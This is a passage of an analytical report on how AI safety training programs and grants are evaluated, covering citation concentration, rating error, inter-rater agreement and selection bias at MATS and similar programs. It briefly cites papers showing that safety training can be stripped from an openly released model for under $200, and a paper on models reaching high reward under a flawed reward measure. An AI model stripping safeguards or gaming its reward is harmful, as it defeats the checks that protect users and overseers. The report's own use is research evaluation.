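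The $50 million is for the next two years, while the 80 people came through earlier, smaller programs, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful cost per person. At the rough value of $125,000 per researcher from Scott Alexander's survey, Kairos would have to add 400 people who would not have entered the field anyway to break even. That is five times as many people as it has found so far. Some of the money will go to work that a count of people doesn't capture, such as helping new organizations get started.

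Kairos also reports that its most promising participants now start having an impact after about 5 to 9 months, compared with the 1 to 3 years it expected when it began. Part of the difference could come from looking at recent successes, which leaves out people who take longer. Someone who joined a program in January 2026 and needs two years to find a job would be missing from a count made at the end of 2026. Checking every cohort after the same intervals, as with alumni records, would avoid this.

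### Bergal's case for more field-building

Bergal's multiplier argument works only if people's careers can be changed on purpose. Bergal cites the surveys, along with testimonials from people doing important work, to answer the objection that careers may depend on too many accidents for that, and concludes that some easy interventions "reliably influence people's career trajectories".

The surveys can't show that programs "reliably" change participants' careers, because they measure the share of people in the field who credit a program, not the share of its participants whose careers it changed. The testimonials can't show this either, since Bergal chose them and says so. They do support the weaker claim that programs have sometimes made a large difference to people who went on to do important work. That could justify a cheap program if a few careers are valuable enough.

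Bergal also argues that many of the people Apollo, METR, Redwood and similar organizations are now hiring could found or help lead a field-building organization, and would do more good there. Whether they would do more good depends on how good the next program would be, but the surveys describe the average effect of older ones. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told Bergal that he didn't know how many of these people could do this, but that those who could should strongly consider it.

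Comments on the EA Forum were mostly supportive. One commenter on Multiplier's article was encouraged that the funder would rely on anecdotal evidence, which they thought would have been almost heretical ten years earlier, when randomized trials were the gold standard. But the two can be used together. Anecdotes can suggest which programs deserve a randomized trial, and Animal Advocacy Careers has already run such trials of career advice.

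On LessWrong, readers of Multiplier raised several objections. One thought that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, so programs for beginners should get lower priority. Another commenter replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. A different reader asked whether direct work should take priority if powerful AI may arrive soon. Bergal answered that this counts somewhat against programs for high school students, but that many other people, even some at university, do useful work within a year of starting. Someone also asked about the good that recruits would otherwise have done, for instance in public health. The surveys leave this out, and the loss could be large when a recruit has ten years' experience in a worthwhile job.

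The most serious objection was that field-building may have increased the risk from AI. A commenter argued that earlier field-building led, in a loose sense, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies are counted among its effects, its overall effect so far has probably been strongly negative. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was less sure. He replied that anyone who counts such indirect harms must also count indirect benefits, including a community that has worried about these dangers for years. Bergal agreed, and thinks that without that community the world would face the same risks with less understanding of them. A survey of people who stayed in the field can't test these claims.

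Part of the dispute over new programs is how many participants end up making AI more powerful. One commenter imagined a field with 10,000 researchers doing that and 1,000 working on safety, where a program that sent 500 people to each side would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. A skeptic commenting on Kairos's announcement wasn't satisfied by this kind of reasoning, because if companies need a certain number of safety researchers to keep making progress, training more of both kinds of researcher could speed them up. A commenter from MATS reported that its alumni hold 8 safety jobs for every job advancing AI. The corrected ratio in the 2024 alumni survey was 35 to 1. The definitions may differ, but one would also expect this gap if people who had left safety work were less likely to answer the survey.

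## Measuring how widely outcomes vary

A funder choosing between many small grants and a few large ones needs to know how unequal the results are likely to be. Evaluators can measure this in three ways. The hypothetical fund from the start of this report, whose ten grants were worth 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 180 points, illustrates all three.

- **Share held by the top case.** Here it is 180 out of 200, or 90%. The measure is easy to understand but depends on how many cases there are. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists two papers for a cohort of 31 fellows, with 144 and 18 citations. The top paper has 89% of the total, but with only two papers it had to have at least half.
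- **Ratio of mean to median.** Here it is 20 to 2, or 10. If more than half the cases are zero, the median is zero too and the ratio has no value.
- **Spread of logarithms.** The evaluator takes the base-10 logarithm of each value, so that 10 becomes 1 and 100 becomes 2, and calculates the standard deviation. A result of 1.0 means that a typical case is a factor of ten away from the middle. Zeros have no logarithm, so the fund's two worthless grants drop out, and the other eight give 0.73, a factor of about 5.

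### Why grades and placement rates can't show a tail

If a grant counts as a success when it is worth at least 2 points, six of the ten grants succeed. If the best grant had been worth 18 points instead of 180, the fund's total would have been 38 instead of 200, but six grants would still have succeeded.

Placement rates also don't show how much the successes differ. If 45 of 60 fellows get safety jobs, each of the 45 counts the same, even if one goes on to found an important organization.

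Ratings with a maximum score are only slightly better. MATS reports a median score of 86 out of 100 for fellows' presentations in the winter 2023–24 cohort, so even a perfect presentation could score only 16% above the median. According to MATS, mentors rated 18% of the summer 2023 projects 10 out of 10, so a project far better than all the others would have tied with about ten of them. The h-index of 59 that MATS reports for its publications also doesn't show how far the most cited papers exceed the rest. It means that 59 papers have at least 59 citations each, and a paper with 1,000 citations adds no more to it than a paper with 59.

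Answers can vary much more widely when a question has no maximum. MATS asked summer 2023 fellows how large a grant they would have wanted in place of their one-to-one coaching. The median answer was $750 and the mean was $3,705, about five times as much. One fellow said $40,000 and confirmed that this was not a typo. That answer made up 18% of the total if all 60 fellows responded, and more if fewer did.

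### Between people: citations

Citation counts have no maximum, and evaluators can observe them. The broadest data on MATS alumni come from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which covers cohorts from winter 2023–24 onward. For the earliest group, it gives a median of one publication and a mean of about 42 citations per fellow. Dividing the mean by the median would be a mistake because they measure different things, citations and publications.

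The analysis has no named author. Its MATS overview page is dated 10 May 2026, and notes such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI agent did much of the work. Its creator had access to internal application data. The publication tracker has 584 entries, but the table by cohort covers only 382 people, perhaps because some fellows appear more than once in the tracker.

MATS also publishes lists of each cohort's papers, with citation counts. The figures below come from adding up the lists in MATS's *Summer 2023* and *Winter 2024*.

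| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 60 | 63 |
| Papers listed | 18 | 19 |
| Total citations | 3,857 | 1,238 |
| Median per paper | 56 | 20 |
| Mean per paper | 214 | 65 |
| Mean divided by median | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Top paper's share | 28% | 36% |
| Standard deviation of log10 citations | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The winter list supports the unsigned analysis. Thirty-two of the 63 fellows have at least one paper on it, so the median is one paper. If each fellow gets full credit for every paper they worked on, the mean is 38 citations per fellow, close to the 42 and 46 in the unsigned analysis for two parts of the same cohort.

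Which cohort is more unequal depends on the measure. Summer 2023 has the higher ratio of mean to median, while winter has the higher top share and the wider spread of logarithms. Each cohort has fewer than 20 papers, so these differences are too small to mean much.

Claims about heavy tails are usually about people, not papers. The lists name the fellows behind each paper, so each fellow's citations can be added up. The next table shows totals per fellow for summer 2023, first counting papers and then dividing each paper's citations equally, either among its fellows or among all its authors.

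| What each fellow gets credit for | Top fellow's share | Top five fellows' share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 6% | 29% |
| Citations, divided among the fellows | 28% | 70% |
| Citations, divided among all authors | 23% | 57% |

The cohort looks fairly equal by number of papers, since nobody has more than two, but five of the 60 fellows have more than half of the citations under either rule. In the winter cohort, the top five of 63 fellows have 60% of the citations when only fellows share the credit.

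The rule for dividing credit among a paper's authors can greatly change an individual's rank. One fellow, who worked on two of the most cited papers, with 21 and 57 authors, ranks second if only fellows share the credit but seventh if all authors do.

Thirty-four of the 60 summer fellows have no paper on the list. Some may have papers that MATS left out, and others may have done valuable work of another kind. In the 2024 alumni survey, the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post (45%, according to MATS), which academic citation counts largely miss. MATS also says that some mentors discourage fellows from finishing papers and have them change direction often to develop better research judgement.

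Citations also take time to build up. The median paper has 56 citations in the summer cohort and 20 in the one that followed about six months later. An evaluator who pools old and new cohorts will find a wider spread partly because some papers have had longer to collect citations. The dates next to the papers don't help correct for this, because most are from August 2026, long after the papers came out.

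### Between people: new organizations

Alumni may differ most in the organizations they start, but there is little data on these. In its call for autumn 2026 applications, MATS reported that 10% of its 527 alumni, which would be about 53 people, had co-founded active AI safety startups, and that alumni had founded more than 30 initiatives.

Evaluators can observe the founding of an organization but not its value. MATS notes that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research was one of 58 fellows in its winter 2022–23 cohort. If Apollo has done more good than the other 57 fellows combined, that cohort's outcomes have a very heavy tail. But a count of founders gives Apollo the same weight as a two-person startup, and no one seems to have published an estimate of how much more it is worth. Staff numbers and money raised would at least show differences in size. Counting only active startups also leaves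 out the ones that closed, which belong at the bottom of the distribution.

### Between grants and between programs

For grants, the evidence consists of people's judgements. One participant in Sempere's experiment attributed 71% of the total value of nine grants to one of them, and less than 8% to seven of the others combined. If none of those seven had a negative value, the median grant accounted for at most 2.6% of the total, and the mean, 11.1%, was at least four times as large. Sempere describes the general pattern across participants as similar to a power law, in which a few cases account for most of the total, "though a bit flatter".

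Some of this spread may reflect uncertainty about individual grants. Suppose a rater is sure that one grant was worth 10 points, but gives another a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 1 to 100. Both grants have a median value of 10, but the second has a mean of about 27. Participants in the experiment accidentally gave means before their discussion and medians after it, so this change could account for any narrowing of the spread between the two rounds.

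Estimates of how much programs vary rest mostly on assumptions. For three programs aimed at professionals, modelled cost-effectiveness ranges from 390 to 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, a factor of about 74. The benefits alone range from 26 to 360 QARYs, a factor of 14, and the rest of the variation comes from differences in cost. Costs are fairly well known, but the benefits depend on guesses about how much participants changed their research topics.

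### How rating error inflates the spread

Rating errors make some grants look better than they are and others look worse, so the ratings vary more than the grants' true values.

Suppose a panel rates a large number of grants, and the logarithms of its ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0. Suppose also that the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, which means that a typical rating is wrong by a factor of 5. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the squares of the standard deviations add up:

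1.0² = true spread² + 0.7²

The true spread is therefore √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.71. That may look like a modest correction, but its effect on the tail is large. If the values are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, then

mean ÷ median = exp((2.303 × spread)² ÷ 2)

where 2.303 converts base-10 logarithms to natural ones. The table shows the result, along with the share of value held by the best grants.

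| | Ratings | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of logarithms | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Mean divided by median | 14 | 4 |
| Share held by the best 1% of grants | 49% | 25% |
| Share held by the best 10% | 85% | 64% |

The true values are still heavy-tailed, but much less so than the ratings. If the panel rates a grant at 100 times the median, the corrected best guess is that it is worth about 10 times the median, with a 90% range from 1.6 to 70 times. A funder who relied on the uncorrected rating would expect far too much from a similar grant.

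The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the error, but the 0.7 is invented, and nobody has published a comparable figure for AI safety grants. The guess isn't absurd, because Sempere's participants often gave ranges that didn't overlap when they rated the same grant by two methods.

The top ratings could be even less reliable if a few errors are enormous, for example because someone misread the scale. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, proves something similar about training AI models on a flawed measure of reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an extremely high reward while being no more useful than before. A funder who picks only the highest-rated grants could have the same problem. The paper is on the MATS list for winter 2023–24, with nine citations.

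### What makes the spread look too small

Other problems work in the opposite direction. The most important is that small samples usually miss the largest cases. Suppose an ordinary fellow is worth 1 point, but one in 500 is worth 1,000. The average fellow is then worth about 3 points, and two thirds of the value comes from the rare cases. A cohort of 60 has only an 11% chance of including one. In the other 89% of cohorts, a perfectly accurate evaluation would show no spread, with every fellow worth 1 point. Even a group the size of MATS's 527 alumni would have a 35% chance of including none of the rare cases.

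So a cohort without an obvious star is weak evidence against a heavy tail. But people can use the same reasoning to explain away almost any data against heavy tails, so those who believe in them should say in advance how many cohorts without a star would change their minds.

Measures that leave out harm also make outcomes look more alike. Two papers on MATS's summer 2023 list show that anyone can remove the safety training from a freely available Meta model for less than $200. Someone who sees the papers mainly as instructions for misuse would count them as harmful, but a citation count includes their 208 citations in the total.

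Evaluators who do count harm should report gains and losses separately, because negative values can push one grant's share of the total above 100%.

Citations can also overstate or understate a paper's value. The most cited summer paper, with 1,062 citations, describes a way to find interpretable features inside a language model. Many researchers can build on a method like that, so the high count may reflect the paper's value. But a paper can also be cited often because its topic is popular, and a paper that leads one company to change a dangerous practice may be cited very little. Value could therefore vary more or less widely than citations do, and the people with the most citations may not be those whose work was most valuable.

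### The comparison with global health

People who expect large differences between AI safety programs often point to global health, where some treatments do far more good per dollar than others. Evaluators there can often compare deaths or illness among people who received a treatment with those among similar people who did not. They convert the results into years of healthy life, which lets them compare a vaccine with a bed net. Their estimates also need the correction for rating error, but at least part of the spread in their estimates comes from measured outcomes.

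AI safety has no outcome that evaluators can measure as health programs measure years of healthy life, so they can observe only how widely programs vary in things like costs, jobs and citations. Quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) also put different programs on one scale, but their weights are judgements that measurement cannot confirm.

Evidence from global health suggests that programs with the same goal can differ greatly in value, so funders should not assume they are about equal. Funders can't use it to work out whether the best AI safety program is 3 or 300 times as good as a typical one. Comparisons between treatments are also weak evidence for or against the claim that a few fellows produce most of a cohort's impact, because that claim is about differences between people.

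### Do a few participants account for most of the impact?

MATS believes that impact is concentrated in this way, and gave this as one reason for its demanding application process in summer 2023, when it accepted 69 of 461 applicants. A commenter on its report suspected that the top one to five fellows were responsible for most of the impact. MATS replied that this was plausible and said it wanted to investigate further.

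The citation data fit the view that impact is concentrated in a few people. Five of 60 fellows have between 57% and 70% of the summer cohort's citations, and the true concentration may be greater because of founders like Hobbhahn. Every open-ended measure is very uneven, so an even spread of impact would be surprising.

However, one good reason to doubt that the data show this is that the mentors may explain much of the difference. Papers co-authored by three of the 15 summer mentors, Dan Hendrycks, Lee Sharkey and Owain Evans, account for 80% of the cohort's citations, and Hendrycks's papers alone account for 35%. The commenter who raised the question also noted that a fellow can have great output because a mentor handed over ready-made projects. The best fellows may have gone to these mentors, or other fellows might have done just as well with the same mentors.

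Luck can also explain why a few people account for most of the impact. If 100 people buy identical lottery tickets and one wins, the winner gets all the prize money, even though everyone had the same chance. Research may be partly like this, since a good researcher can't know which idea will catch on. MATS stated a belief that most of the expected impact comes from the most promising fellows. This is a stronger claim than that a few fellows turn out to matter most, because it requires some fellows to be much better bets at the time of selection.

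The evidence that programs can recognize such people in advance is weak. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. Its summary gives the figure as below 25%, which is true of only one cohort. The paper concludes that ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork. But mentors' ratings are a poor test of whether applications can predict exceptional success, because they stop at 10 and averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 in each of the four cohorts that MATS compared. Even a fellow who went on to do a hundred times as much good as the average would have been rated less than 1.4 times the average.

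What a program should do depends on why outcomes vary. If a few applicants are recognizably much better than the rest, the program should select more strictly and spend more on each fellow. If success is mostly luck, the program should admit more people of similar quality, and if it depends mostly on mentors, the program should recruit more mentors like its best ones. An evaluator could start to distinguish these explanations by tracking the most cited fellows' next projects. If they keep producing unusually influential work with different collaborators, ability is a more likely explanation than luck or a good mentor.

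## Checking the raters and the evaluators

Evaluators can count citations or jobs, but they need somebody's rating to judge the quality of a proposal or the promise of a researcher. They can check a rating in three ways: have the same person rate the case again without seeing the first score, have someone else rate it independently, or wait to see whether highly rated cases do better.

Ratings can be consistent over time and between raters without predicting anything. Someone who gives every Cambridge graduate 9 out of 10 will give the same scores next month, and a colleague with the same prejudice will agree with them.

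### Sixty junior researchers, rated twice

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) reports the closest thing to a repeat rating of people in AI safety. An anonymous senior researcher listed people they had met before 2021, 60 of whom were junior and already motivated by AI safety. For each one, the researcher guessed how promising the person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now, often after looking them up online.

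Ratings changed by an average of 0.05 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now seemed most promising had initial ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher concluded that their first impressions were about right on average but noisy, and that they were bad at spotting great people from a single meeting.

The researcher treated the numbers with some caution because the "first" ratings were guesses made years later. Someone who knows that a person did well can easily believe they had expected it, which would pull the old ratings toward the new ones and make the changes look too small. Hindsight could also exaggerate a change if the researcher remembered a surprising success as more surprising than it was. The average change of almost zero is also weak evidence, since a person reconstructing old scores may center them on the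 same middle value as the new ones.

The 1.37 is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the ratings differed between people. If both sets of ratings had the same spread, then

(standard deviation of changes)² = 2 × spread² × (1 − correlation)

where a correlation of 1 means that the two sets match perfectly apart from a constant shift, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The researcher said only that most scores were between 5 and 8. If "most" means two thirds, the spread was about 1.5 points and the correlation was 0.58, which is respectable for a first meeting. If it means 87%, the spread was about 1 point and the correlation was 0.06, so the first impressions were nearly worthless.

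Some of the change was probably real, because junior people improve. What the ratings meant may also have changed. A high rating originally meant that someone would more likely than not get a job at an AI safety organization or do something similarly good. On rereading that definition, the researcher suspected that such jobs were harder to get than they had assumed, so the same rating meant less.

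A program could run a much cleaner test by mixing 50 of last year's applications, with the names removed, into this year's pile. The applications would be identical, so any change in score would be rating error. Dividing the standard deviation of the changes by √2 gives the typical error in a single rating. An evaluator needs that number to correct a spread of scores inflated by rating error.

### Do different raters agree?

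In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

The table shows how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the members of the other pair. Comparing across pairs matters, since people who have just talked to each other may agree only because one gave in.

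| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers' judgements agreed 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Baig and colleagues emphasize a rise to 68%, but that figure includes only the confident judgements. It is based on 65 comparisons, too few to be sure that discussion helped even the confident researchers.

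Agreement was higher, around 80%, when a confident researcher had also scored two proposals at least two points apart. So a funder can take a strong preference seriously, but a slight one is almost no help in predicting what another rater would think. Real applications may be easier to rank than these proposals, which all came from one model and could have been unusually similar in quality.

On a set of the clearest comparisons, the best AI rater tested, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Reversing the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so AI raters can also fail the repeat check.

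Raters can disagree because they value different things. A commenter on LawrenceC's post pointed out that many AI safety researchers consider some of their colleagues' work useless or even harmful, and that raters can easily confuse their judgement of a person with their judgement of that person's research agenda. The commenter suggested rating junior people on skills useful for many agendas.

This may have happened at MATS, where reviewers score each fellow's research plan and mentors separately rate the fellow. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between the plan scores and the mentor ratings in three successive cohorts. It calls this a decline, but with 72 to 98 fellows in each cohort, the differences could easily be due to chance. The plan scores also had almost no correlation with later publications, though the last cohort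 had had little time to publish.

People also disagree about whether MATS fellows are getting better. In an online exchange in 2025, a critic called it "very very obvious" that the typical fellow had become worse, and said that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Someone from MATS replied that measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, had consistently risen.

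MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average mentor ratings of 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16 for the three cohorts up to summer 2025, and 7.52 for the next one. The roughly flat ratings for those three cohorts don't show that quality was flat, because mentors who compare each fellow with the previous year's will give an average of about 7 however good the fellows are, and the mentors themselves change. The critic suggested looking at each mentor's ratings over time, which would at least remove the effect of changing mentors. It would not settle whether a fellow with better technical skills and less interest in AI strategy is an improvement.

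### Do applications predict performance?

In the unsigned MATS analysis of May 2026, application features explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in a cohort of 57 fellows, 34% in a cohort of 67 and 26% in a cohort of 55.

Even these modest figures are probably too high, because with so few people a model can explain some of the variation by chance. The model appears to have used five features for the first cohort and nine for the others. Five meaningless features would explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people on average, slightly more than the 8% that MATS found. Adjusting for this reduces the three figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

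Error in the mentors' ratings also limits how well anything can predict them. If half of the variation in the ratings is error, even a perfect measure of a fellow's ability would explain only the other half. An applicant's later performance also depends on things an application doesn't show. Beth Barnes, who ran an AI evaluations project when LawrenceC's post came out, wrote there that she was often very uncertain about candidates even after long work trials, and that how well they did depended heavily on things like how much attention she had given them. Barnes's own employers had judged her badly too, and one AI lab had discussed firing her.

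Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found something similar in a *JCI Insight* study of programs that train people as both doctors and scientists. Nothing they measured about applicants predicted performance in the program, later research effort or eventual workplace, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths.

MATS's application included a timed coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that a randomly chosen applicant who got in outscored a randomly chosen one who did not about 70% to 78% of the time. But among those who got in, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

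### Why a useful test can look useless

The coding result is weaker evidence than it seems, because mentors rated only the people who were admitted. Admission removes most low scorers, and when the remaining scores hardly differ, they can't explain much of the difference in performance, a problem called range restriction.

Suppose a test score has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and a program admits a tenth of them.

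| Group | Correlation between test and performance |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.50 |
| Admitted on the test score alone | 0.23 |
| Admitted on the test plus another quality that matters equally and is unrelated to the test | 0.14 |

The correlation is lowest in the last row because anyone admitted with a poor test score must have been especially strong in the other quality. A program that looked only at its own participants might conclude that the test was nearly useless, drop it, and admit weaker applicants.

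Pooling the three MATS cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.05. This correlation is lower than range restriction alone would produce in this example, so MATS was probably giving the test too much weight. But the test may still be useful for turning away people who can't program.

The program's overall application score shows a similar drop. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that, in a random pair of applicants where a research team ranked one and no team ranked the other, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. When both had reached the final stage, the figure was 68%. The 82% is partly circular, because the score decided who could reach the final stage.

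A student group at Yale interviewed and scored applicants to its introductory fellowship on effective altruism. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* compares those scores with how involved the fellows later became in the group. The correlations in four cohorts were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The group had advised others to be selective, but then withdrew that advice.

A commenter objected that basketball teams are right to choose tall players, even though height has little to do with pay among professionals. The organizers replied that range restriction couldn't explain everything, because in some semesters they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. They also couldn't learn much by following up with rejected applicants, because rejection itself may discourage people. But each cohort had at most 17 fellows, and the confidence interval for the first ran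 from −0.75 to 0.5, which is consistent with the interview being either very good or very bad.

The group then admitted everyone it interviewed and kept the scores for later comparison, so its own choices no longer restricted the range of scores. A program that can't do this could admit a few applicants at random from below its usual cutoff. Formulas can also correct for range restriction, but the simplest ones assume that the program selected applicants on that score alone, which MATS did not.

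### Errors in the unsigned analysis

Several summaries in the MATS analysis don't match its detailed results. Some of the mismatches are in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, which brings many of the findings together.

| Subject | Summary | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows in the analysis of applications | 37, 58 and 55 | 57, 67 and 55 |
| Fellows rated 8 or higher, by cohort | 25–35% | 22–40% |
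| How alumni say MATS helped them | Connections and resume, not skills | Skills were the most common answer |

Most of these change little, but the last one reverses a conclusion. Someone who read only the summary would think MATS mainly helps people get ahead of other candidates.

The analysis also overstates how far mentors' four rating scales (domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission) measure a single thing. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, one factor explains 60–69% of the variation in each cohort, though the summary says 60–80%. If every pair of scales were equally correlated, the correlations would be about 0.5 to 0.6, high enough that four high scores for one fellow are clearly not independent evidence. But a second factor explains another 21–23%. The summary gives this as 10–15% and advises against reading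 much into it.

The analysis calls the overlap a halo effect, meaning that a mentor who likes a fellow rates everything about them highly. The overlap could also arise because good researchers tend to be good at several things. Having a different person fill in each scale would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Who should do the evaluating?

Thomas-Walters thought that the better-funded programs among the 17 in the 2026 audit tended to have less rigorous evaluations, and contrasted AI Safety Camp, which had an outside assessment, with BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million but reported a success rate without defining it. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had commissioned its study because its fundraising was largely unsuccessful, and that better-funded programs had no strong reason to commission one. He added that MATS has the most money of the 17 and tries to share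 a lot of data.

Kidd's explanation is plausible, and a few programs can't establish a trend. But if programs pay for public evaluations only when they are short of money, outsiders will know least about the programs with the largest budgets. Funders could change that by making an evaluation a condition of large grants.

Kidd also expected that Coefficient Giving had privately reviewed its other large grantees, as it had MATS. He thought an independent analysis would not necessarily be better, since Coefficient Giving employs most of the field's top grantmakers. A critic replied that people in AI safety often claim that the usual rules don't apply to them. Kidd then clarified that a capable independent team would obviously be preferable. But he thinks such a team needs safety expertise, which is hard to hire when grantmakers are already struggling to find staff.

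The critic also rightly noted that grantmakers and evaluators answer different questions. A grantmaker asks whether a program is the best available use of money, and can reasonably decide that it is without knowing how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. Although Coefficient Giving is independent of MATS, it is not independent of its own earlier decisions to fund the program.

Only some parts of an evaluation need expertise in AI safety. A measurement specialist could find missing alumni, classify their jobs and calculate a confidence interval without judging which research reduces risk. A panel of safety researchers who disagree with each other could then judge how valuable the results were. Publishing the two parts separately would let readers accept the measurements even if they reject the panel's judgment.

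Conflicts of interest, like the one that keeps Kidd from funding an evaluator, are harder to avoid in a small field. Arb Research handled its ties to AI Safety Camp fairly well by giving the evaluation to someone who had none, though the camp still paid for it. An evaluator paid by several funders, under a contract that lets none of them stop publication, would have less reason to please any one of them.

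### What could Coefficient Giving publish?

A commenter who would like to fund independent evaluations suggested that Coefficient Giving start by publishing its own rough calculations for grants above $10 million. This would take little extra work if staff have already done the calculations. Other donors could use the results, applicants could compare programs, and critics could find mistakes. Outsiders can infer from the continued funding that the reviews of MATS were probably favorable, but they can't tell whether the reviews used a comparison group or relied on what alumni said.

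Another commenter wondered whether revealing how the funder makes decisions might corrupt the process, presumably because applicants would learn what to write. That is a reason to withhold some criteria, but not to withhold the results of a review of money already spent. The worry about embarrassing individual grantees also doesn't apply much to an organization that received $10 million.

In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell reviewed its grants to New Incentives, which gives cash to families in Nigeria on certain conditions, and found that the program had been about twice as cost-effective as expected. The reasons included economies of scale, efforts to cut costs, and a fall in the value of Nigeria's currency, which made each donated dollar buy more. The final figure alone would have made the gain look like the result of the charity's work and GiveWell's judgement, when it was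 partly luck.

Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reviews its first open call for organizations that help people into high-impact careers. Coefficient Giving received 474 applications and awarded about $13.1 million to 28 organizations. It had forecast only a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and it published this miss. About half of the grants fund work across causes, and global health is the most common focus of the rest, so they provide little evidence about AI safety programs in particular.

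The review evaluates the choice of grants, not their results. It estimates that each dollar will create about $5,500 of social benefit. If the roughly 15% of grants without an estimate are equally good, the whole round would be worth about $72 billion. Coefficient Giving calls the estimates early and uncertain. The $5,500 figure is a mean weighted by grant size, with no median or range, so a few very optimistic estimates could account for most of it.

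The review also notes that applicants monitor their outcomes in widely varying ways, and says that the team is "considering an internal project to help set and share clearer standards". The same team used nearly identical words 14 months earlier about charities that raise money for other charities, in Basnak (2025), *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP*. Neither post gives a date for the project, and the team does not appear to have published any standards yet. The team is separate from the capacity-building team, which funds much of AI safety training.

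Standards would affect who gets funded. Coefficient Giving judged many of the career programs by how many high-impact career changes they could produce for their budget. Without a shared definition of a career change, programs that count more generously have an advantage. One of the 28 grants, to a fellowship that places economists in governments, pays for measuring the fellowship's long-term effects. AI safety funders could fund similar measurement for the programs they support.

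### What a report must state

Whoever does the evaluation, readers can check it only if the report states:

- who did the work, who paid for it, what ties they had to the program, and who could change or block the report;
- how many people or grants it was supposed to cover, how many it has results for, and how it chose them;
- how it defined each outcome, when it fixed the definition, and how long after the program it checked;
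- the number of people behind every percentage, and a range for every estimate;
- what it used to estimate what would have happened otherwise, even if that was only the participants' opinion;
- which costs it included;
- for ratings, how many people rated each case, how often they agreed, and whether they already knew how it had turned out;
- which planned results are missing, and how another researcher can get the data.
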